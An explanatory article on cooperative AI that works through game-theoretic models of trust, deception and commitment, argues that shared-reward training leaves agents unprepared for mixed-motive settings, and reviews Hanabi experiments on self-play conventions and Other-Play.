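# Training AI agents to cooperate when their interests only partly align: trust, deception and commitment

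## Shared, opposed and mixed interests

Cooperative AI is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how agents, both human and machine, can make one another better off. In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that plays a board game, a self-driving car, or a language model that negotiates a price for its user. Sometimes all the agents want the same outcome, and the only difficulty is coordinating to reach it. More often their interests partly agree and partly conflict. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an early manifesto for the field, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) traced the problems of trust, deception and commitment to these mixed cases. Explaining why requires some game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and a little machine learning, since many of the agents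 learn their behaviour from experience.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the outcome, and it includes everything the player cares about, such as what happens to its neighbour. A kinder player who would behave differently therefore has different payoffs and is playing a different game.

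A strategy is a plan of action. In a game played only once, it is a single action or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions. In a longer game, it is a rule for what to do after every possible history of play.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. Most of the difficulty with cooperation arises because an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. In some games, every equilibrium leaves room for a Pareto improvement.

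### Three classes of game

Suppose two warehouse robots meet head-on in an aisle, and each can steer to its own left or its own right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they block each other and each earns 0. This is a common-interest game because whatever is better for one robot is better for the other. It has two equally good equilibria, and a robot can fail only by misjudging which one its partner expects.

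In a game of pure conflict, one player's gain is always the other's loss. For example, two players each show a coin. If the faces match, the first wins a point from the second, and if they differ, the second wins a point from the first. This is called a zero-sum game because the payoffs always add up to zero. Chess and two-player poker are also zero-sum. No outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

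Mixed-motive games combine shared and opposed interests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an introductory course, gives the example of two friends who want to meet in town but cannot communicate, and who prefer slightly different meeting places. If each gets 2 points for meeting at their own favourite spot, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 for failing to meet, both would rather meet than not, but they disagree about where.

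Interactions range from pure common interest to pure conflict, and few are at either extreme. Dafoe and colleagues cite a count of the simplest games, which have two players and two actions each. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 of them, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with a third player, because some pair can usually gain by cooperating, if only against the third. Such counts are weak evidence of how often each kind of interaction occurs in real life, and Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is rare there. But that belief fits ordinary experience. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that the members of a family, a sports team or a workplace have goals that neither match perfectly nor oppose each other perfectly. It adds that agents with almost identical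 ultimate goals can still end up in a mixed-motive situation if they have different information.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each agent gains by defecting, that is, by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Its name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied, in which two prisoners can each stay silent or testify against the other.

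The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also presents the dilemma as a trade, which makes the payoffs easier to follow. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each values the cap they have at 1 and the other's cap at 2. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to give their cap away (cooperate) or keep it (defect). In each cell below, Bill's payoff comes first.

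| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives her cap away, Bill gets 2 by giving his and 3 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Either way, he gets 1 more by defecting. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Rose, so both defect and get 1 each. That is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, with 2 for each, but neither player can bring it about alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how language models behave in social dilemmas, uses the same payoffs and describes cooperating as giving up 1 to give the other player 2.

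For the argument to hold, Bill needs to know only his own payoffs. He doesn't have to predict what Rose will do or assume that she is rational. Tewolde and colleagues point out that defection remains dominant even if the two can talk first, as long as nothing they say is binding.

### Repetition and tit-for-tat

Players who will meet again have more to consider, because a defection today can cost them cooperation tomorrow. Whether this is enough depends on what they know about the end. Suppose both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth there is no future left to protect, so both defect. In the ninth they can foresee this, so nothing they do will affect the tenth round, and they defect there too. The same reasoning runs back to the first round. (People do not actually play long games this way, apart from the last few rounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes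 this as a sign that some of the assumptions about rationality behind the argument are unrealistic.)

The unravelling depends on a known last round, so theorists usually assume that play continues after each round with a fixed probability d. Payoffs in the next round are then weighted by d, those in the round after that by d², and so on.

Now let both players adopt a rule of permanent punishment: cooperate until anyone defects, and from then on defect forever. A player who keeps to the rule expects

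2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d).

A player who breaks it takes 3 in the current round and gets 1 in every later one:

3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d/(1 − d).

Keeping to the rule is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, or d ≥ 1/2. With d at 0.8, which Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments, cooperation is worth 10 and defection 7. With d at 0.25, the figures are about 2.7 and 3.3, so defection is better. The comparison is the same in every round, so if a player has no reason to defect now, it has no reason to plan to defect later. The punishment is also believable, because once the other player is going to defect forever, the best reply is to defect too.

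John Nash noted in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft that permanent punishment is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of d. A long enough future therefore makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but does not guarantee it.

Permanent punishment is also brittle, because a single slip ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit-for-tat won. It won again in a second tournament, although all 63 entrants had seen the results of the first. Axelrod credited four properties of tit-for-tat: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it resumes cooperating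 as soon as the other player does, and it is simple enough for the other player to work out. With the payoffs used here, it earns 2 a round against a copy of itself. Against a player that always defects, it loses only the first round, earning 0 in that round and 1 in each round after. The threshold is the same as before, so when d is 1/2 or more, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself.

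Tit-for-tat's reputation has since suffered somewhat. In the rerun of 2004 and 2005 that most closely followed Axelrod's rules, it finished fourteenth out of fifty, and results in any such tournament depend heavily on which other strategies enter. A more basic weakness is that it handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they go on taking turns defecting. Each could average 2 by cooperating but now averages 1.5, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss. The usual fix is to forgive some defections. How many depends on the payoffs. With the ones used here, in long games with rare errors, a player can forgive up to half before less forgiving strategies start to profit from its generosity.

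### Trust, deception and the commitment problem

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a player is never better off cooperating, whatever they believe about the other player. Studying trust requires a game in which beliefs affect the best choice, such as the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues use. An investor has already put 1 dollar into a trustee's business and must decide whether to put in another 4. The business quadruples whatever is invested. Without seeing the investor's decision, the trustee chooses whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them all.

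| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor declines** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Let p be the investor's estimate of the probability that the trustee will share. Investing then yields 10p on average, and declining yields 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p. Investing is better when 10p exceeds 4 + 2p, that is, when p is above 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because the possible gain and loss from investing are equal. Compared with declining, the investor gains 4 if the trustee shares (10 against 6) and loses 4 if the trustee does not (0 against 4).

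An agent trusts another when it takes an action that will leave it worse off if the other acts selfishly, because it expects the other not to. Cooperating in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is trust in this sense, since it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 if the other player turns out to be a defector and raises it over many rounds otherwise.

The trustee does better by keeping the money whatever the investor does, getting 20 rather than 10 if the investor invests and 4 rather than 2 if the investor declines. An investor who works this out sets p to zero and declines. Both then get 4, when they could have had 10 each.

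Suppose the trustee can send a message before the investor decides. The investor puts p at 0.3 and is going to decline. If the message "I will share" raises that estimate to 0.6, the investor invests, and a trustee that always meant to keep everything collects 20 instead of 4. This is deception, which means causing another agent to hold a false belief because its mistaken action benefits the deceiver. An honest error does not count. Agents whose interests coincide have no motive to deceive each other. For example, a warehouse robot that announces "left" and steers right blocks both itself and its partner.

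Dafoe and colleagues note that conflicting incentives give agents reasons to misrepresent what they believe and intend, and that listeners may ignore messages that take no effort or sacrifice to send. This also hurts honest agents, because a trustee that intends to share would send the same message as a liar, so the investor cannot tell them apart and has no reason to heed either. A costly signal can tell them apart because it is an action too difficult for the wrong kind of agent to fake, such as earning a good grade in an arduous course to prove ability.

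Even a trustee that makes its promise sincerely can still earn 20 by breaking it and only 10 by honouring it, so an investor has grounds for doubt without suspecting a lie. This is the commitment problem, an agent's inability to make a promise or threat that others have reason to believe it will carry out. If the trustee could make it impossible to keep the money, it would earn 10 instead of 4. Agents therefore look for commitment devices such as contracts, which remove options or change payoffs.

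Threats have the same problem, as tit-for-tat shows. After a single lapse by a partner that also plays tit-for-tat, the injured player must retaliate, which sets off the alternating feud described above. If d is above 1/2, the injured player would do better to ignore the lapse than to carry out its threat. A player committed to permanent punishment, by contrast, loses nothing by following through once the other player has done the same.

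### Agents that learn

Bill and Rose can reason about a table of payoffs, but many artificial agents learn their strategies through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, without being shown the right move, it adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more total reward. The designers choose the reward, which serves the same role as payoffs in game theory.

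Researchers usually model several agents learning in the same environment as a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, and every agent picks an action. The state and the joint action (the list of all the agents' actions) determine the probability of each possible next state, and each agent's own reward function determines what it receives. In another of the Cooperative AI Foundation's examples, a group of people fish from one lake. The state is the number of fish, an action is how many to catch, the next state depends on how many are left to breed, and each fisher's reward is their own catch. Markov games can be sorted into the same three classes as simpler games. The agents have a common interest if all the reward functions are the same, and the game is pure conflict if there are two reward functions that always add up to zero. The lake is mixed, because every fisher wants the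 stock to last but gains from taking more.

Learning agents usually give less weight to later rewards. Mathematically, this works much like the chance that play will stop, so the threshold from the repeated prisoner's dilemma applies too. An agent that gives a reward in the next round less than half the weight of the same reward now has no selfish reason to cooperate, even under the threat of permanent punishment.

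Self-play is the easiest way to give a learning agent partners. The agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its partners improve as it does. This works especially well in two-player games of pure conflict. An equilibrium strategy in such a game has a worst-case guarantee that holds against any opponent, so an agent that finds one through self-play is also protected against opponents it hasn't trained with.

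The aisle game offers no such guarantee. One training run may settle on steering left and another on steering right. Each agent then scores a perfect 1 with its own copy, but the two block each other every time they meet. Cross-play exposes this problem by pairing an agent with partners it did not train with. Tewolde and colleagues apply cross-play to language models by running every possible match-up among the six they study. An agent's average score in a mixed-motive game then depends on which other models are in the pool, and a model that does well among partners that are easy to deceive may do badly once they are removed.

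## Why shared-goal training is not enough

The simplest way to get learning agents to cooperate is to give them all the same reward. Dafoe and colleagues expected much of the research on cooperation to keep to such common-interest settings. They did not object to this work, but argued that it is not enough on its own, because an agent that trains only with partners who share its reward gets no practice at handling trust, deception and commitment.

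The distinction is older than the term "cooperative AI". In *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, Kraus (1997) sorted the problems facing designers of interacting programs along five dimensions, including whether the agents work toward the same goal or are "self-motivated", each seeking its own benefit. Her example was enterprises that trade online through software agents. Two agents of the same enterprise share its goal. When one enterprise's selling agent meets another's buying agent, each serves its own side, though both may gain from a deal. Kraus recommended operations research for agents with a joint goal and game theory for self-motivated ones.

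Dafoe and colleagues credit Kraus with arguing for the study of mixed motives as well as common interest. Her main thesis was broader: AI researchers should borrow methods from every field that studies many interacting entities, including physics. But one of her projects, Diplomat, ran into problems of trust, deception and commitment. The program negotiated in the board game Diplomacy, where players could break promises and give false information, and nobody enforced agreements. Diplomat looked for deals that were good for the other side too, because a partner might otherwise make a better deal elsewhere. The partner also had to believe that Diplomat was profiting, or it would suspect Diplomat of planning to break the agreement. Diplomat would need neither precaution if its partners shared its score.

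### What researchers had been studying

Dafoe and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the taxonomy of 144 two-player games described in the previous section. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on either player's two actions leaves the game unchanged, so each game appears four times among these pairs, leaving 576/4 = 144 distinct games. The players rank the outcomes identically in 6 of these games and in exactly opposite order in another 6, so pure common interest is as rare in the taxonomy as pure conflict. The remaining 132 games combine common and conflicting interests.

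The study also examined which kinds of multi-agent research different fields cite. It used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to classify multi-agent papers as work on pure conflict, mixed motives or common interest. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning gave about 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers.

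Dafoe and colleagues call the labels a rough proxy. A keyword cannot separate a paper that studies chess from one that mentions it in passing, and a paper may cite another to build on it, to criticise it or out of habit. But the same keywords were applied to every field's citations, so random mislabelling is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The count is decent evidence that, up to 2020, machine learning paid more attention to pure conflict than neighbouring fields did. It is much weaker evidence that machine learning neglected mixed motives in particular, because at least 85% of the citations went to something other than pure conflict, and these percentages don't show how that remainder was split. The count is also consistent with the view that machine learning needed more games with a shared score, so the case for mixed motives has to rest on what a shared score leaves out.

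The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress on common-interest problems than on those where interests only partly align. This is plausible, because a firm whose warehouse robots block one another bears the whole cost and will pay to fix it. But if two firms' agents fail to strike a bargain, each firm loses only its own share of the gain, and it may respond by building an agent that bargains harder. The Foundation gives no funding figures to support its judgement.

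### What a shared reward removes

Suppose two agents both receive the payoff u(x, y), where x is one agent's action and y is the other's, and u is largest at (x\*, y\*). If one agent plays x\*, the other can do no better than y\*, because u is at its maximum. The best joint action is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and neither agent has an incentive to deviate from it.

Lying loses its point for the same reason. A false message that leads the listener to a worse action lowers u, and the speaker receives u too. (A speaker might still exaggerate a danger to a partner that always underrates it. Both would gain from the result, so this is not deception in the sense used here.)

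When two agents share the same objective u, their promises need no outside enforcement. Suppose u is highest when one agent plays x\* and the other plays y\*. If the first agent announces x\* and the second believes it, the second plays y\*, and x\* is then the first agent's own best action. Dafoe and colleagues call such announcements "self-committing". Neither agent needs to worry that the other is selfish, since a selfish partner also maximises u, although the partner could still be incompetent.

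The prisoner's dilemma shows how a shared goal affects training. Suppose Bill and Rose each receive the sum of their two payoffs instead of only their own.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

When the reward is the total payoff, cooperation strictly dominates, so a learning agent will come to give its cap away whatever its partner does. If the same agent then plays the original game against a partner that maximizes only its own payoff, the partner gets 3 in every round and the agent gets 0. Retaliation would have protected the agent, but it had no reason to learn to retaliate, because each retaliation would have lowered its training reward by 1.

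Agents that share a reward still have to coordinate. The two robots in the aisle game have identical payoffs but can block each other. Partners may also lack a common vocabulary or a fast enough way to communicate. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a rover on Mars, which must sometimes act without knowing what its controllers want because messages take between 3 and 23 minutes to arrive.

Coordination can be hard even when nobody is tempted to cheat. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two motives for defecting: greed, when defecting pays more than mutual cooperation, and fear that the partner will not cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt, in which the players' interests mostly align, has only fear. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, a shared stag is worth 1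 to each, a hare is worth 0, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the partner will join is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. If both hunters think the probability is lower than that, both will hunt hares.

Talking can remove this kind of doubt. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, describes villagers who each know only their own cost of hunting. Hunting brings each of them a payoff of 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are two villagers, whose costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.1. Each will hunt only if their cost is below p, the probability that the other hunts, and the chance of having a cost that low is p/1.1. Because the villagers are in the same position, p must equal p/1.1, which is true only when p is zero, so nobody hunts. If both first announce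 "yes" or "no", a villager with a cost below 1 can truthfully say yes, and one with a higher cost gains nothing by pretending. Both hunt if both say yes, which happens about 83% of the time.

### How conflict degrades talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that people can send without penalty, whether true or false. The villagers can rely on it because none of them gains by misleading the others. In a zero-sum game it is worthless. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the subject, every equilibrium gives both sides the payoffs they would get if the listener ignored the speaker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out what happens when interests partly align.

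Suppose an engineer knows how much money a repair needs, and a manager decides how much to grant. The need, m, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager wants the grant, y, to match the need, so her payoff is −(y − m)². The engineer wants a fixed amount b more than the need, so his payoff is −(y − m − b)². Both know b, which economists call the bias.

Exact honesty cannot last, because if the manager took every figure at face value, the engineer would ask for m + b. If she then deducted b from every request, he would add 2b. Vague messages are more stable. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender, here the engineer, divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains m.

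Dean derives the size of the intervals from two conditions. First, a manager who knows only that m lies in a certain interval grants the midpoint. Second, an engineer whose need falls exactly on a cutoff between two intervals must be indifferent between the two grants, or he would misreport needs close to it. Take three neighbouring cutoffs r < s < t. At s, the engineer's ideal grant is s + b, and it must lie halfway between the midpoints on either side:

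s + b = ½[(r + s)/2 + (s + t)/2].

Rearranging gives

t − s = (s − r) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L and there are N intervals, their lengths add up to NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and this sum must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N different messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b at 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The three messages mean "between 0 and 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "between 0.47 and 1". The highest message is the vaguest because large requests are the ones the engineer is tempted to make falsely. With b at 1/4, two messages would require 1 < 1, which is impossible, so nothing he says can inform her.

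| Bias b | Most messages possible | Manager's average loss, relative to no information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (uninformative) | 100% |

Nobody deceives anybody in these equilibria, because the manager knows the engineer's bias and draws correct conclusions from what he says. But the engineer can no longer convey some of what he knows, and this hurts them both. On average the grant equals the need, as it would if he reported m precisely, so vagueness gets him no extra money and only adds errors. With b at 0.05, his average loss is about 0.018, and binding himself to exact reports would cut it to 0.0025. Merely promising to report exactly wouldn't help, because once the manager believed the promise, the engineer would want to break it.

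These figures hold only for this distribution and these payoffs, and the model leaves out evidence, reputation and repeated meetings. Whatever the bias, it also has an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are random and the receiver ignores them. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) give some reason to expect more informative communication. They assume that players use only strategies that keep messages and actions in order, so that a larger need never leads to a smaller request. Under a further technical condition, players who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour end up in an informative equilibrium.

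### Information problems and commitment problems

The engineer has facts he cannot credibly share and a promise he cannot credibly make. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell for the claim that one of these two problems is responsible whenever rational agents fail to cooperate.

The claim comes from a puzzle about war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's argument, uses the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. The disputed land is worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 10. The strong state can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and the weak state 20 − 10 = 10. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives the strong state between 70 and 90, so it is puzzling that they ever fight.

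Private information can explain why the states fight. If the weak state thinks the odds are even, it expects 40 from war (half the land's value of 100, minus a war cost of 10) and will accept nothing less. That leaves at most 60 for the strong state, which expects more than that from war and so prefers to fight. Announcing the true odds does not help, because a state with worse odds would make the same announcement. A commitment problem can also lead to war, even when both sides agree on the odds. If gaining land would make the strong state even stronger, it cannot credibly promise to leave the rest alone, and the weak state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

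*The Causes of War*, a set of UC San Diego lecture notes, lists at least four causes rather than two, adding stakes that the parties cannot divide and the costs of peace. On indivisible stakes, Powell argues, as Dafoe and colleagues report, that the parties could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. If they don't, it is because the loser could not be relied on to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem. The two-cause claim also applies only to rational agents. Learning agents can also fail by never finding the agreement.

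Even so, the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. In the prisoner's dilemma both players know all the payoffs, so more information cannot help. If Bill could bind himself to cooperate exactly when Rose does, she would get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so she would cooperate. If he bound himself to cooperate no matter what, she would defect and get 3.

### Altruistic agents and obedient agents

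No law of nature makes AI agents selfish, so developers could try to avoid the whole problem by building altruistic ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers this objection, and its reply is economic. Developers have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit as well as friendly, because a user whose agent gives too much away has grounds to replace it. (Later experiments with language models measure how much altruistic agents lose to selfish ones.)

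The altruism would also have to be strong. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so an agent will cooperate only if it values the other player's payoff more than half as much as its own; at 40%, it still defects.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a game called the Traveler's Dilemma to show that even agents that care almost entirely about the common good can end up with the worst outcome. Two agents each supply one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The overall quality of the service equals the quality of its weaker part, and humanity cares only about the overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, 2 for a tie, or nothing for choosing the higher.

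If both agents choose a quality of 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6 while the other stays at 7, it gets 6 plus a bonus of 4, or 10. Once both are at 6 they get 8 each, and dropping to 5 brings 9. The same incentive to go lower exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. That would still be the only equilibrium if the scale ran to 700, where a bonus of 4 would be trivial. Removing the bonus would remove the incentive, so shared-goal training would work in principle, but only if every developer gave every agent exactly the same goal.

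Much alignment research aims to make an agent share its user's goals, so that the two have a pure common interest. Dafoe and colleagues argue that success would solve only what they call the vertical problem, between a person and the machine that serves them. The horizontal problem, between people whose goals differ, would remain even if each of them had a perfectly loyal agent.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two charitable funds, each with 10,000 dollars to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2, a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and a dollar spent on the other town's streets at 0. In units of 10,000, both funds get 4 if both spend on the climate and 3 if both clean streets. If only one cleans streets, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. This is Bill and Rose's game with 2 added to every payoff. If each fund hands its money to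 an AI agent that follows the fund's values perfectly, both agents clean streets, and making either agent more loyal to its fund would not change that.

### Learning to coerce

Training for mixed motives may teach agents to coerce as readily as to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues raise this objection against their own programme and concede much of it. Understanding what a partner wants also shows an agent where that partner is vulnerable. An agent that learns to send messages others believe can use that skill to lie, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Designers cannot simply remove the harsher skills, because cooperation often depends on punishment, as in tit-for-tat. Agents that cooperate well with each other may also harm outsiders, as firms do when they fix prices.

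They hypothesize in reply that if cooperative skill improves greatly and for nearly everyone, the net effect will usually be good. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Two chess players who both train hard, for example, end up about as evenly matched as before. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller predatory ones. The argument about cancelling depends heavily on nearly everyone improving. If one company or state gets the better negotiating agent first, nothing cancels its advantage until others catch up.

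Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers could favour skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Cheap talk may be one, since an agent that loses by listening can stop listening. Contracts may be another, because everyone who signs must consent. Commitments that an agent can make alone are more dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each gets 1 if both swerve. A driver who can visibly lock the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, and gets 1.5 while the other gets 0.5. Dafoe and colleagues suggest building test environments that measure how inclined an agent is to coerce. Training on a shared reward alone would not remove the danger, because it gives an agent no practice at recognising or resisting threats.

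## Hanabi and Overcooked: cooperation with a shared score

Hanabi is a card game, and Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. In both, all players receive the same score, and Dafoe and colleagues named them as examples of common-interest games. In the best-known experiments, from 2019 to 2021, researchers trained fairly small neural networks from scratch, each to play a single game. The main finding from that period is that an agent can play almost perfectly with copies of itself and still fail with other partners.

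### How Hanabi works

In Hanabi, two to five players each hold cards that everyone else can see but they can't. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card in the stacks, up to 25.

On its turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A play succeeds if the card is the next one in its colour's stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand, for example "your first and third cards are red". Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and a discard earns one back.

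In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for AI. They calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and up to four from completing stacks. That is too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose the red stack is empty and Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red. It could be any red card, but Ann would have little reason to spend a token on a card he can't use yet. Ben infers that it is a 1 and plays it.

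Psychologists call this kind of reasoning about what others believe and intend theory of mind. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners use it in their first game. Experienced players take it further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack has reached 1, the red stack is still empty, and Ann tells Cal that he holds a 2. Cal assumes it is the white 2 and plans to play it. Ben, whose turn comes before Cal's, can see that the card is actually the red 2. The hint makes sense only if Ben himself holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, so he plays that card. Cal's red 2 then succeeds too, and a single token has led to two points. (Cal's false belief benefits him too, so Ann has not deceived him.)

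### Private conventions

The strongest five-player program in Bard and colleagues' comparison was written by hand and averaged 24.9 points. It uses a code that packs information about every teammate's cards into a single hint. Each player sees everyone's cards except its own, so it can work out the part of the hint about the other players' cards and deduce the part about its own. The code is a convention, an arbitrary rule that helps only players who know it.

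Learning agents develop conventions too, without anyone writing them down. Bard and colleagues trained one type of agent for 20 billion turns, and it then averaged 22.7 points in two-player self-play. Different training runs produced different conventions. One agent used colour hints to indicate that its teammate could probably discard the fourth card. Another used each colour to indicate a different card to play.

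The researchers then took ten of these agents, added one trained by another method, and ran 1,000 two-player games for each pairing. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves and far less with one another, and some scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner. Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule. Under the official rules, a team that loses all three lives gets zero, whereas many researchers let it keep the points it has earned. Bard and colleagues found that this choice matters a great deal with unfamiliar partners, because misunderstood hints make teams lose lives. They also tried pairing their learning agents with a hand-written program called SmartBot, but it crashed because the agents made moves that its code assumed no player would make.

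Separate training does not always produce incompatible conventions. Rainbow, the other method in the study, learned nearly the same strategy in every run, mostly using rank hints to indicate that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues speculate that this was partly because Rainbow's memory covers only the previous action, which limits how elaborate its codes can be. Rainbow averaged 20.6 points in two-player self-play, about two fewer than the first method, but with far less training.

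### Other-Play

Private conventions arise because self-play rewards an agent for making arbitrary choices that its copy is certain to share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy. Two separately trained agents have only a 1 in 9 chance of having settled on the same lever, so they average about 0.11. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out without prior agreement.

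Other-Play is a training method that finds such choices. It relies on the symmetries of the game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two levers that each pay 1. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average of

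J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy with its labels shuffled. If both players' strategy is "pull lever 3", the shuffle leaves the partner on lever 3 only one time in nine, and the average is 0.11. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it always earns 0.9.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game. An agent cannot learn that "blue" means "discard your first card" if its partner may see the same hint as yellow. Hints about rank can still carry special meanings, because a 1 and a 5 play different roles in the game.

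For each training method, the researchers trained 12 agents with different network designs and random starting points, then paired them all. Some versions also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
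| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2, so they are almost no help in predicting how well an agent will do with an unfamiliar partner. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues attribute this to card prediction encouraging agents to act on what the hints literally reveal.

They also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The human teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a team lost its last life. On matched decks, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. The study was small, and teams with the Other-Play agent still lost all their lives in 45% of games. The self-play agent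 had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so cross-play among such similar agents can badly overstate how well an agent will play with people.

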